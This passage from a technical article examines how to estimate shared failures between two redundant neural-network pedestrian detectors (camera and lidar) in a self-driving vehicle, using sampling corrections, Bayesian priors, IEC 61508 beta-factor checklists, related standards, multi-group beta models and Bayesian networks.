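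Reweighting corrects this. Clear days make up 90 percent of normal driving but 50 percent of the test, so each clear-day encounter gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each encounter at night or in rain gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted number of joint misses is then

3.3 × 1.8 + 570 × 0.2 = 120

Its standard error is about half as large as in the original test, with the same number of encounters. This method is called importance sampling.

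The engineer must weight the counts of shared misses and of A's misses before dividing one by the other. B shares 6 percent of A's misses on clear days and 38 percent at night or in rain. Three quarters of A's misses happen at night or in rain, so B shares 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 38 = 30 percent of A's misses overall. Weighting the two percentages by the share of encounters instead gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 38 = 9 percent, which is too low.

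Reweighting can also make the estimate less reliable. If only 1 percent of the test encounters came from clear days, each would have a weight of 90, and one joint miss among them would add 90 to the weighted total. The weights also correct only for the conditions on the list. If the drivers chose the most dangerous crossings for their night drives, the night encounters would still be harder than typical ones, whatever their weight.

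Betschinske and colleagues found no published use of importance sampling in road tests of this kind, although researchers often use it in simulation. They think the main obstacle is describing a route, because its shape, traffic and weather involve so many variables. Littlewood and colleagues stress that test cases for software must be statistically representative of real use. For A and B, a few broad conditions with known frequencies are safer than a detailed model with guessed frequencies.

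### Tests chosen because a channel failed

Developers like to keep recordings of past failures for finding and fixing faults, but these recordings can badly distort an estimate of dependence. Suppose the developers keep only the 780 encounters in which at least one channel missed the pedestrian. A misses 400 of these and B misses 500, so independence would predict 400 × 500 / 780 ≈ 256 joint misses, but there are only 120. The correlation is +0.27 in the full test but −0.73 in this set, which suggests that each channel compensates for the other's weaknesses.

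The negative correlation comes entirely from the selection. The developers discarded every encounter in which both channels detected the pedestrian, so in the remaining encounters B missed every pedestrian that A detected.

Collecting only A's failures does less harm. If the set contains all 400, or a random sample of them, it still gives the correct share of A's misses that B also misses, 30 percent. It cannot give B's overall miss rate, and the engineer needs A's miss rate from another test to calculate the joint failure probability. The set also becomes outdated when the developers retrain A on it. A will then detect many of these pedestrians, but that is weak evidence of how often A and B miss the same new ones.

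The estimate depends even more on how the developers found A's failures. Customers' vehicles could upload a recording whenever the channels disagree, for instance when B detects a pedestrian and A does not. This would collect A's 280 unshared misses but none of the 120 shared ones, because the channels agree when both miss the pedestrian. The estimate of β would be zero however many recordings the vehicles uploaded.

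Some methods try to estimate the missing cell without labels. They treat the sensors like several imperfect medical tests for one disease and infer each one's error rate from how often they agree. If such a method assumed independent errors and no false alarms for A and B, it would estimate the number of joint misses as

280 × 380 / 99,220 ≈ 1

when the true number is 120. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that extended versions of these models relax the assumption of independence. But two channels that never report the 120 people cannot by themselves reveal how many there were, so the extra information must come from other sensors or further assumptions.

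*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* tested a related method on real data from five sensors with overlapping views and checked the results against a high-resolution lidar and human labels. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied such a method to Waymo driving data. Their estimates could get close to the true reliabilities but changed with the parameters they chose. For A and B, it would be safer to label a random sample that includes encounters where neither channel reported anything.

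### Using earlier evidence

The probability that a system is safe after passing a test depends on how many systems were safe to begin with, as well as on the test's error rates. Berk and colleagues give an example in which 20 of 100 systems meet the safety requirement, and a test passes half of these but only 5 percent of the others. The test passes ten good systems and four bad ones, so 29 percent of the systems that pass don't meet the requirement.

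Bayesian estimation includes such earlier knowledge explicitly. The engineer starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of β is before the test, and updates it with the test results. For the share of A's misses that B also makes, a convenient prior has two parameters, a and b. They act like a shared misses and b unshared misses from an earlier test. If A then misses m people and B shares k of those misses,

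updated average = (a + k) / (a + b + m)

A flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. For A and B it gives 121/402, or 30 percent, the same as the direct estimate, because with so many misses the choice of prior has little effect.

The choice of prior matters more when there are no joint misses. If A misses 100 people and B detects all of them, a flat prior gives a 95 percent upper limit of 2.9 percent. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative with a = b = ½, gives 1.9 percent because it puts more weight on values near zero. Betschinske and colleagues compare these two kinds of prior for failure rates and recommend the flat one until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

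Data from an earlier vehicle can mislead even more. Suppose its channels shared five of 100 misses, and the developers use this as the prior for a new pair, setting a = 5 and b = 95. In the new pair's first test, A misses 50 people and B misses 20 of those 50, or 40 percent. The updated average is 25/150, or 17 percent, because the old data count for twice as much as the new. If the developers give the old data a tenth of their weight, the average is 34 percent.

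There is no standard way to choose that weight, according to Betschinske and colleagues, and even a small software change can alter a system's behavior enough to make earlier results unrepresentative. The developers should therefore also calculate β with a flat prior. If the new pair meets its target only when the old vehicle's data is included, they need more test encounters.

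## Whether hardware separation and diversity checklists carry over

Counting joint misses takes synchronized recordings, reliable labels and hundreds of failures. Engineers who lack such data usually estimate β with a checklist. The best-known checklist, in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, covers only hardware. It has 37 questions about how people design, test and maintain the channels, grouped under eight defenses such as separation and diversity. Each "yes" earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β.

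### From answers to a beta factor

A committee draft of the standard (IEC, 1997) sets out the points. It has 39 questions instead of 37, but its points for separation match those that Govardhan Rao reproduces from the current edition. Sensors and logic (the electronics that process their signals) have separate columns, each with a maximum of 100 points.

Suppose the developers of channels A and B use the sensor column. The camera and lidar have separate cables and circuit boards but share a cabinet. They work on different physical principles. The designers have analyzed possible common causes and received training on them, but the maintenance staff have not. The vehicle is new, so nobody has years of experience with it. Both sensors have passed tests for vibration, temperature, humidity and electromagnetic interference.

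| Defense | Maximum | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | 7 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | 13 |
| Complexity, design, maturity and experience | 10 | 5 |
| Assessment, analysis and feedback | 10 | 6 |
| Procedures and human interface | 10 | 4 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 10 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 10 | 7 |
| Environmental testing | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 67 |

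A second table converts the total into β.

| Equipment | β below 45 points | β from 45 points | β from 70 points | β from 120 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Logic | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

A and B score 67 points on the checklist, which gives a β of 5 percent, but the β measured in the test drives was 27 percent. Each channel missed about 450 people in 100,000 encounters, so a β of 5 percent would predict about 24 joint misses, but 120 occurred. No set of answers could have produced a β of 27 percent, because the highest value the checklist gives for sensors is 10 percent, for a pair with no points.

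Five percent may still be reasonable for the failures that Annex D covers, such as cameras and lidars that stop working. But multiplying it by the rate at which the networks miss pedestrians would be a mistake. The score would stay at 67 even if the developers gave channel B its own backbone, labels and toolchain.

Small changes to documentation can matter more. If the developers documented a procedure for analyzing every field failure and feeding the results back into the design, they would earn four more points, which would raise the total to 71 and lower β from 5 to 2 percent without changing either network. One of the draft's worked examples scores 44.5, just below a boundary, and the draft converts that score to 2 percent in one row and 5 percent in another.

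The choice of column also changes β. A note in the draft puts programmable sensors in the logic column if they are enclosed in the same vehicle as the main logic. With the same answers and basic hardware self-tests, A and B would score about 57 in that column. Their β would be 2 percent instead of 5, even though they would lose the credit for using different sensing principles.

### Why self-tests earn extra credit

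Only automatic self-tests can raise a score above 100. They help because a common cause often disables channels at different times. IEC explains that if a shared cooling fan stops, the second channel may fail tens of minutes after the first. A self-test can detect the first failure and shut the system down safely before the second.

The checklist therefore splits the points into X, for defenses that self-tests make more effective, and Y, for the others. For faults that self-tests can detect, the score is

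S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y

Z ranges from 0 to 2, depending on how thorough and frequent the tests are. A and B have 37.5 X points and 29.5 Y points. With Z at 2, they would score 142, and β for detectable faults would be 1 percent.

This reasoning doesn't apply to missed pedestrians. A and B face the same person at the same moment, so there is no delay in which to react. A self-test of memory and wiring won't detect that a network never learned to recognize people in wheelchairs. Z therefore has to be zero for such failures.

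### The eight defenses applied to trained networks

Many of the checklist questions apply unchanged because the vehicle still contains hardware. Others could apply to the networks if engineers reinterpreted them.

| Defense | Keep for the hardware | Reinterpret for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | cables, boards, cabinets | none |
| Diversity | different electrical designs | technologies, manufacturers, design teams |
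| Complexity and experience | over-voltage protection, conservative ratings | simplicity, years of successful use |
| Assessment | failure analysis of parts | feedback from field failures |
| Procedures | off-site repair, fixed cable positions | staggered maintenance |
| Competence | training of maintenance staff | training of designers |
| Environmental control | limits on temperature and dust | restricted access |
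| Environmental testing | vibration, humidity, interference | none |

The checklist questions about separation carry over unchanged for the equipment, because a wall or a second circuit board stops heat, water and electrical faults from spreading. They don't apply to what the networks learned, because separating the hardware can't remove a labeling error that was already in both networks when they were installed.

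Different sensing principles earn 7.5 points, the most for any diversity question in the sensor column. A and B should get some credit for this, because darkness affects the camera but not the lidar. But a vehicle that drives mainly at night gets the same points as one that drives mainly in fog, which weakens both sensors.

Using different manufacturers also earns points, unless one product is a re-badged version of the other. Two suppliers that fine-tune the same public backbone come close to re-badging, although their finished weights differ. A question about manufacturers should therefore cover the origin of the weights.

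In the logic column, channels get two points if their designers did not communicate during the design. Knight and Leveson's students were told not to discuss their programs and still made the same mistakes. Two machine-learning teams that never communicate can also download the same dataset, so comparing what the teams used is more useful than asking whether they communicated.

**Complexity and experience.** The draft's example of a simple system has no more than 10 inputs or outputs per channel. A camera network has an input for every pixel, so it could never earn that point. Another question gives credit for techniques with more than five years of successful use. Convolutional networks meet this condition, but a new set of weights has no field record. For A and B, experience should mean encounters that these particular networks have handled under a similar operating profile. An update to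 the weights would then start a new record.

The question in this group about whether the channels exchange no information except for voting and diagnostics needs no change. A design that fuses camera and lidar features in one network would rightly receive no credit for it.

Hardware designers can often remove a common cause once they have found it, for example by adding a second fan, but developers usually have to retrain a network and then check whether the weakness is gone. Retraining both channels on the same field recordings and labels can also couple them. If vehicles upload recordings only when the channels disagree, those recordings will include no cases that both channels missed.

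**Procedures.** Staggered maintenance earns three points. Technicians work on one channel and let the self-tests run before starting on the other, so that one bad calibration cannot disable both. Developers could update software the same way, releasing new weights for A and recounting the joint misses before updating B. Inspecting similar items whenever one fails also earns credit. For A and B, this would mean running B on every recording in which A missed someone.

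**Competence.** Training designers to understand common-cause failures is worth five points and is just as useful for learned channels, though different people need it. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds questions about training for those who write the safety requirements and the application software. For A and B, the questions should also cover the people who write the labeling guideline and choose the backbone.

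**Environmental control.** Locked cabinets keep people from tampering with the electronics. The equivalent for a network is restricting who can change its training data, labels and weights, since an attacker could use any of them to plant a backdoor. Temperature and dust limits still apply to the hardware, but a sensor operating within those limits can still send the network scenes unlike any in its training data.

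The question on environmental testing is worth 20 of the 100 points. A pass shows that the camera still delivers images when it is cold, wet or vibrating, but not that the network can find a pedestrian in those images. A and B earned full marks even though nobody tested their detections in rain.

Only 18.5 of the 67 points that A and B earned come from questions that bear on learned behavior. These questions concern the sensing principles, failure analysis, design reviews and the designers' training. A and B would still earn the other 48.5 points if both computers ran identical copies of one network.

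### How other checklists weigh the same defenses

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems of machinery, has a shorter list in its Annex F. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, the list gives 15 points for separating signal paths, 20 for using different technologies or physical principles, and 15 for protection against over-voltage and similar stresses. The remaining 50 points cover well-tried components, failure analysis, training and the environment. A system needs 65 out of 100, and the standard's simplified calculation then assumes a β of 2 percent. A and B could pass with 85 points, 50 from the first three measures and 35 from environmental tests, and would lose no points for sharing labels and a backbone.

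The lists also disagree about the relative value of defenses. In the IEC draft, pairing programmable electronics with relays scores 7 points, and putting channels on separate circuit boards scores 4. BETAPLUS, another scoring method, reverses the order. Reliability, Maintainability and Risk's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* gives up to 115 points for a computer paired with relays and up to 140 for separate boards (the sums of its two columns). Both lists can be useful, but their scores can't both be accurate measures of how much each defense reduces β.

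NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the US nuclear regulator, focuses on diversity and divides it into seven attributes: design, equipment manufacturer, logic-processing equipment, function, life cycle, signal and logic. The life-cycle attribute covers the people and organizations that develop the system.

These categories fit A and B better than a list of boards and cables. The channels have signal diversity, because one receives images and the other receives distances. They have little logic diversity, because both networks started from the same backbone. They have no functional diversity, because both must recognize a pedestrian before the vehicle brakes. A simple channel that brakes for any large object in the vehicle's path would add some functional diversity. The life-cycle attribute could also cover labeling vendors and the fleets that recorded the data.

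NUREG/CR-7007 was written for conventional instrumentation and control systems. An engineer who applies its seven attributes to A and B still has to find out how many failures each difference between them removes.

### Where the points come from

In the 1997 draft, IEC acknowledged that it had no data on hardware-related common-cause failures to calibrate the method, so it based the tables on engineering judgment. Govardhan Rao and colleagues later criticized the standard for not explaining how IEC assigned a value to each question, which makes it hard to add new questions.

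The draft also calls the justification for linking common-cause failures directly to random hardware failures "tenuous", though it reports that the two are correlated in practice. It suggests that parts that break more often need more repairs, and each repair is another chance for technicians to make the same mistake in several channels. More complex systems also have more parts that can break and more places for design errors. Neither explanation connects the failure rate of a camera's electronics to the number of pedestrians its network misses.

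Field data suggest that the checklist's range for β is too low even for some hardware. The SINTEF researchers' new averages for valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters were 11 to 20 percent, all above the 10 percent that the checklist gives to equipment with no points.

By contrast, the train maker Alstom found the checklist's values too conservative, according to Govardhan Rao. Those values raised the calculated failure rates so much that systems could miss their safety targets, and designers then had to add measures that the actual risk might not justify. But Alstom had no historical database from which to estimate β, so its complaint does not establish that the true values were lower.

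In 2025, Govardhan Rao and two colleagues compared the checklist with 30 common-cause events from Alstom's records. They included events in which several components failed from one root cause, and groups of separate events with the same root cause. They sorted the causes into three categories and compared them with the share of the checklist's points in each.

| Category | Common-cause events | Share of events | Share of IEC points |
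|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 19 | 63% | 20% |
| Design | 10 | 34% | 52% |
| Environmental | 1 | 3% | 28% |

The most frequent single cause, with five events, was documentation that lacked enough detail, as at Davis-Besse.

Govardhan Rao also calculated that a system with every defense except the operational ones still gets a β of 1 percent for logic and 2 percent for sensors. A full set of defenses scores 100, and losing the operational fifth leaves about 80, which is in the same band of the conversion table. A railway could therefore ignore the largest group of causes in Alstom's records without changing its calculated β.

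This is good evidence that the conversion is too coarse, but weaker evidence that the points should match the shares of events. Thirty events from one company are a small sample. Design causes may also be less common in the records because the design defenses worked. If so, moving points from design to operation would give engineers less reason to keep the defenses that prevented failures. To estimate the value of a defense, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without it.

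The nuclear industry comes closest to having such data, because its operators have recorded common-cause events for decades. Govardhan Rao describes a proposal by Park, Park and Lee that uses nuclear failure records to assign values to new questions about digital technology. No comparable records link the defenses of machine-learning channels to the failures those channels share.

### Adding questions to the old method

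Govardhan Rao and colleagues proposed a longer checklist with 33 new questions, which makes 70 in total. One of them concerns whether the channels run separately developed software. The method replaces the old points with a rating for each of ten defenses. A defense with less than half of its possible points has low support and contributes 10 to a susceptibility score. Medium support contributes 5 and full support contributes 1. Then

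β = (susceptibility score / 100) × maximum β

β can range from 1 to 30 percent. Its maximum is 10 percent for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20 percent if the culture is moderate and 30 percent if it is poor.

The method is easy to extend, but it would give learned channels too much credit because a question that does not apply counts as a "yes". If half the questions under every defense concerned relays, cabinets and other items that are irrelevant to a network, the network would have medium support from all ten defenses before its developers had done anything. In a company with a strong safety culture, β would then be 5 percent.

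The safety-culture factor is also a problem because raising the company's rating from moderate to strong would halve β for every system the company makes. A good safety culture may well lead developers to find more shared weaknesses, but it does not remove those already in A and B. The method could give the measured 27 percent only if the assessor rated the safety culture as poor and nearly every defense as weak.

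### What AI safety standards add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing functional safety standards to class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. The report also discusses redundant and diverse models, and a conventional function that supervises the AI.

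The next edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. The draft scope of Part 1, published as BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, covers class I, and class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft also allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. The computer running A and B could therefore have a high integrity level without the standard covering the networks' behavior.

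The new edition was close to completion in late 2026. Voting on Part 2 closed on November 13, and IEC (2026) listed it as still in development. Its Annex E introduces requirements for common-cause failures, whereas Annex D of the current Part 6 contains only guidance. According to IEC, the third edition of Part 6 adds a common-cause method for redundant devices on a circuit board and advice on estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals. These additions should help with the vehicle's electronics, but they do not include checklist points for backbones or labels.

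Other guidance focuses on the quality of each model. Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers of road vehicles to look for gaps in their datasets. The European aviation regulator EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean evidence that developers have managed a model's data, training and testing properly. Two networks could each meet such requirements and still be derived from the same earlier model.

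UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is a better model for a checklist. Developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. The standard contains long lists of prompts, which are topics the argument should address, and developers must justify omitting many of them. Prompts are not scored, so a strong answer on one topic cannot offset a weak answer on another.

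### Questions for learned channels

Engineers should keep using the hardware checklist for cables, power supplies and circuit boards. For the networks, they could answer the following questions and support each answer with evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

| Question | Evidence | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the requirements and labeling guidelines leave out? | a random sample relabeled without the old guideline | in the scooter calculation, omitting one group from both datasets caused 12 times as many joint misses as random omissions |
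| Which situations are missing from both training sets? | coverage tables for each channel and for the pair | separate halves of one dataset did not reduce joint errors |
| Who or what labeled each dataset? | vendor, guideline version and labeling model | an automatic labeler's errors can reach both channels |
| Which ancestors or teachers do the weights share? | lineage records and a backbone swap | two X-ray networks from one backbone shared 87% of errors, compared with 82% for networks trained from scratch |
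| Did the developers select both networks on the same validation data? | a record of each selection | selection can leave the same gap in both |
| Which detections does conversion change in both channels? | results from before and after conversion | an optimizer changed the outputs of 28 of 93 classifiers |
| Which conditions weaken both sensors? | synchronized tests, counted by condition | fog dims the image and the lidar echo together |
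| What has changed since the last test? | a recount after each update | β belongs to one pair of networks and one operating profile |
| How many people did both channels miss? | joint and separate counts, with an interval | the other answers cannot provide β |

If the developers do not know an answer, they should treat the item as shared, following He and Yu's rule. For A and B, the answer to the fourth question would reveal the common backbone. The reviewer would then request the swap test, and its result would show whether replacing the backbone is worthwhile.

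The experiments described earlier suggest that giving each checklist question a weight would fail. For example, the fraction of errors that the detector SSD shares with YOLOv8n is twice the fraction it shares with FCOS, although its design differs from both. A question about architecture would give both pairs the same points.

The answers also depend on each other. The value of a second labeling vendor depends on the guideline that both vendors follow, and adding up separate points for each would miss this. A total also lets developers offset a serious weakness with easy points elsewhere, as A and B did with environmental testing.

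Points make assessors consider every question, make two designs easier to compare, and give engineers a number before a prototype exists. A list of prompts keeps the first advantage but loses most of the other two.

For an early design, engineers can try several assumed values of β instead. Suppose each channel will miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the system may miss no more than one in 10,000. The pair then needs a β of about 10 percent or less. At 30 percent it would miss three in 10,000, and at 60 percent six. Both values are within the range that researchers have measured for pairs of networks, so the engineers should plan for better channels or a simple third one before they build the vehicle. They should label the values of β as assumptions and replace them once they have counted joint misses.

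Checklist points might become useful later, but developers would first have to publish their checklist answers together with joint-miss counts for many pairs of channels, including pairs that differ in only one defense. Researchers could then estimate how much each defense helps and test the estimates on new pairs. Some defenses might have no stable value, because their effect depends on the task or on what else the channels share.

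## Combining the estimates into a judgment on the whole system

Suppose the developers of A and B can accept at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ joint misses per encounter, or 50 in the 100,000 encounters of the test drives. Whether the pair passes depends on how the developers estimate the joint misses.

| Method | Joint misses per encounter | In 100,000 encounters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | pass |
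| Hardware checklist, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24 | pass |
| Count joint misses | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 120 | fail |

The judgment should rest on the count from the third method, because the first two methods only predict what it measures. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the result either. The 95 percent interval for the count is roughly 100 to 140, and even if similar encounters on the same drive doubled its width, the lower end would be about 80.

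After improving the channels, the developers will have to test them on new encounters. The true rate of joint misses could easily be higher than the rate they observe, so for the 95 percent upper limit to stay below 50, a test of 100,000 encounters may contain at most 38 joint misses, or fewer if they cluster by drive. The developers therefore need to prevent about 82 of the 120 joint misses.

### Assigning the joint misses to causes

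To choose a remedy, the engineer reviews each joint miss and assigns it to the first cause in the table that fits. The last column gives each cause's risk reduction worth, which is the current failure probability divided by the failure probability without that cause. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* takes this measure from fault tree analysis.

| Cause | Rule for assigning a miss | Joint misses | Left without this cause | Risk reduction worth |
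|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolchain | either network detects the person before conversion | 3 | 117 | 1.03 |
| Labels | the training labels left out people like this one | 36 | 84 | 1.43 |
| Backbone | people can recognize the person in both recordings, but probes on both networks fail | 15 | 105 | 1.14 |
| Weather or light | no earlier rule fits, and it was night or raining | 60 | 60 | 2.00 |
| Unassigned | no rule fits | 6 | | |

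All the misses except the six unassigned ones happened at night or in rain, but the engineer assigned only 60 of those 114 to weather or light. If the labeling guideline told annotators to skip anyone without a clear outline, the people left out would mostly be in dark or wet scenes. Counting misses by condition alone would then attribute some to weather or light when the labels caused them.

No single remedy would bring the number of misses below 38. Removing the effect of weather and light would prevent the most misses, but 60 would remain. Fixing everything else on the list would leave 66. Only addressing weather and labels together would be enough, leaving 24. The developers should start with the labels, because they can fully correct a guideline without restricting where the vehicle can drive.

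Engineers can keep the vehicle from driving itself in the worst weather, which prevents joint misses in those conditions, whatever their cause. If 2,000 of the 100,000 encounters occur in heavy rain at night and include 80 of the 120 joint misses, excluding those conditions leaves 40 joint misses in 98,000 encounters. Correcting the labels would then probably bring the pair's joint miss rate below the limit.

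A narrower restriction may also work. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, the estimated injury risk from vehicles partly blocking the lane was about ten times the total budget. They found that their own vehicle's speed influenced the result most, and that more accurate braking control would hardly help. A lower general speed limit would have made the system much less useful, so they limited only how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

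### When causes overlap

Assigning each miss to one cause can misstate how many misses a remedy would prevent, because some misses have more than one cause. Suppose 20 of the 36 people assigned to labels would have been detected in dry weather despite the missing labels. Removing the effect of weather would then prevent 80 misses instead of 60. Correcting the labels would still prevent 36, but the two remedies together would prevent 96, not 116, because either one would prevent the same 20 misses.

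The error can also go the other way. If rain hid 20 of those 36 people so thoroughly that no network could have found them, correcting the labels would prevent only 16 misses.

The developers can check whether they assigned the joint misses to the right causes by retraining channel B with each combination of old or new backbone and old or corrected labels, several times each. If the corrected labels alone leave about 84 joint misses, the assignment to labels was right. If they leave 104, something else also causes the 20 extra misses. Suppose the corrected labels alone leave 84 and the new backbone alone leaves 105, but both changes together leave 78 instead of the expected 69. About nine misses then needed both causes, so either remedy alone prevents them.

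Without such a test, a remedy can do harm. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* gives an example with invented data, in which a camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes because those scenes are mostly sunny and the clear weather helps. An engineer who saw only the correlation might brighten all the images, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. Shifting the images toward medium brightness instead would lower it to 5.39 percent.

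### Channels in several common-cause groups

The usual beta-factor model has one β for one group of channels. Kančev and Čepin (2012), in *A new method for explicit modelling of single failure event*, let a component belong to several groups. Each group w has its own factor β_w, and each channel fails with probability p:

P(group w fails together) = β_w p

P(a channel fails independently) = (1 − Σβ_w) p

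Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, applied the method to the software of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Eight processors run the same program, and each of four divisions has two processors that read the same sensors. Every processor therefore belongs to a group of eight and a group of two. Shorthill and colleagues gave these groups β values of 0.429 and 0.568 respectively, which leaves only 0.3 percent of a processor's software failures independent.

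Those values came from a scoring table based on expert judgment, so they have the same weakness as the hardware checklist. For A and B, the engineer can use counts instead. Dividing each cause's joint misses by an average channel's 450 misses gives 13.3 percent for weather and light, 8.0 for labels, 3.3 for the backbone, 0.7 for the toolchain and 1.3 unassigned. These shares add up to the measured β of 27 percent.

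With two channels, this only splits β into parts. The method becomes useful if the developers add a third channel, C. Suppose C uses radar, has its own backbone and also misses 450 people, but shares the labeling guideline and toolchain with A and B.

| Group | Shared causes | β | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | labels, toolchain | 8.7% | 39 |
| A and B | weather or light, backbone, unassigned | 18% | 81 |

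An analyst who put all three channels in one group with a β of 27 percent would predict 120 triple misses and reject the design. With two groups, the prediction is 39, plus less than one for people whom A and B miss together and C misses independently, so the design would meet the target of 50.

This prediction is probably too favorable, because it assumes that the people whom A and B both miss are no harder than average for C to detect. In Nagao and Machida's simulated traffic, a third detector failed on roughly three quarters of the cases where the other two both failed. If C missed just one in seven of the 81 people, the total would exceed 50. Developers can use the method to judge whether a third channel is worth building, but they would still have to count triple misses.

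Shorthill and colleagues point out two other limits. The method requires identical components with equal failure probabilities, and the β values of overlapping groups can add up to more than one, in which case the analyst has to scale them down. A preprint by Čepin extends the alpha-factor model to several groups in a similar way.

The list of groups can also become unmanageable. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the number of possible groups. For two labeling guidelines, two backbones and two toolchains, the formula gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups, and experts have to discard the unlikely ones. Even a long list can miss a shared cause. The same report describes four mathematics programs, from different companies and written in different languages, that produced the same wrong result in 1990.

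### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network to connect scene conditions to the limits of lidar perception.

The simplest network for A and B has one variable for the condition, "clear day" or "night or rain", with an arrow to each channel. Using the miss rates from the test drives,

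P(both miss) = 0.9 × 0.0011 × 0.0017 + 0.1 × 0.030 × 0.035 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This matches the earlier estimate of about 11 joint misses in 100,000 encounters, which assumed independence within each condition, so the pair would pass the test that it actually failed. An engineer who adds only a rain variable will make almost the same mistake as one who assumes independence from the start.

One correction is to add an arrow from A's result to B's. B's table then contains the measured share of A's misses that B also makes (6 percent on clear days and 38 percent at night or in rain), and the network gives a joint-miss probability of 1.2 × 10⁻³. This matches the observed count but does not explain why A and B miss together. It is more useful to add the other causes as variables, such as the intensity of the rain and whether the labels covered this kind of person, and then check that the network still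 predicts about 120 joint misses.

A Bayesian network can also estimate the effect of a remedy better than a fault tree, which normally treats basic causes as independent and either present or absent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* gives another example with invented data, in which dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and confuses the other. Removing dense traffic would eliminate system failures according to the fault tree, but only make them 3.6 times rarer according to the network.

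The overall miss rate in that example is 2.5 times the rate in scenes where nothing hides the object. But preventing objects from being hidden would cut misses only by a factor of 2.0, because scenes with a clear view also tend to have less traffic. The network can also be used to break down the harm from dense traffic by sensor. About 82 percent comes through the second sensor alone, 2 percent through the first alone, and the rest only when traffic affects both at once.

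The modified beta-factor method suits three or more similar channels that share different fixed items, such as toolchains or backbones, especially early in a project. A Bayesian network is better when causes vary from one encounter to the next and engineers can measure them. The network is better for A and B because rain and darkness matter so much, but it needs more data. Werling and colleagues note that beta-factor parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. The same is true of the network's tables, especially for clear days.

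### What happens if it rains more

Let f be the fraction of encounters that happen at night or in rain. At the joint miss rates measured in each condition,

P(both miss) = 0.0114f + 0.000067(1 − f)

| Night or rain | Joint misses per encounter | β | Target of 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | met |
| 3.8% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 | just met |
| 10% | 12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.27 | missed |
| 30% | 35 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.32 | missed |

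β changes little between the last two rows because each channel also misses far more people. Anyone who watched only β would hardly notice that the vehicle had become much more dangerous.

A change in the operating profile could also reverse the judgment after the repairs. Suppose 24 joint misses remain per 100,000 encounters, 20 of them at night or in rain. A winter in which 30 percent of encounters happen in those conditions would raise the rate to about 63 per 100,000. The yearly average might still meet the target, so the developers should check each season and region separately.

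Salay and colleagues similarly divide drives into conditions that don't overlap, then combine the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. This works only if the channels perform the same within each condition as they did in the test. "Night or rain" in another city could mean heavier rain or darker streets, and reweighting the old counts would not reveal the difference.

### When to repeat the analysis

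A change to either channel can alter the joint misses, even if the other channel stays the same.

| Change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Retraining A or B | run both networks on the stored recordings and recount |
| New backbone | check the weight lineage, train several times and recount |
| Toolchain update | compare both networks before and after the update, then recount |
| New region or season | reweight the old counts, then record new encounters |
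| New sensor or mounting position | record new encounters with both sensors |
| New labeling guideline | relabel the test set if the definition of a pedestrian changed, retrain and recount |

The first three checks can be largely automatic because they reuse stored sensor data. But stored encounters lose their value for validation if developers use them to find and fix errors. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to validation data. The developers of A and B should also add new recordings regularly.

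### Monitoring disagreement on the road

Customers' vehicles can record every encounter in which only one channel reports a pedestrian. In the test drives, A alone missed 280 pedestrians and B alone missed 380, so the channels disagreed in 660 of 100,000 encounters. If the rate on the road rises well above this, the operating profile, a sensor or a network may have changed. False alarms also cause disagreements, so people need to review a sample of the recordings.

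Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through the same simulated traffic. Baidu's Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed its path, while Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier. They propose checking each channel's planned path against the objects that every channel reports, which would expose this kind of error while the vehicle is driving. They also point out that all channels may share some weaknesses, in which case no channel can correct the others.

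Counting disagreements does not measure joint misses. Suppose a faulty update makes both A and B miss 100 people they both used to detect. Joint misses rise from 120 to 220, but the channels still disagree 660 times. If the update instead makes B miss 100 of the 280 people only A used to miss, joint misses also rise to 220, but disagreements fall to 560, which would look like an improvement on a monitoring chart.

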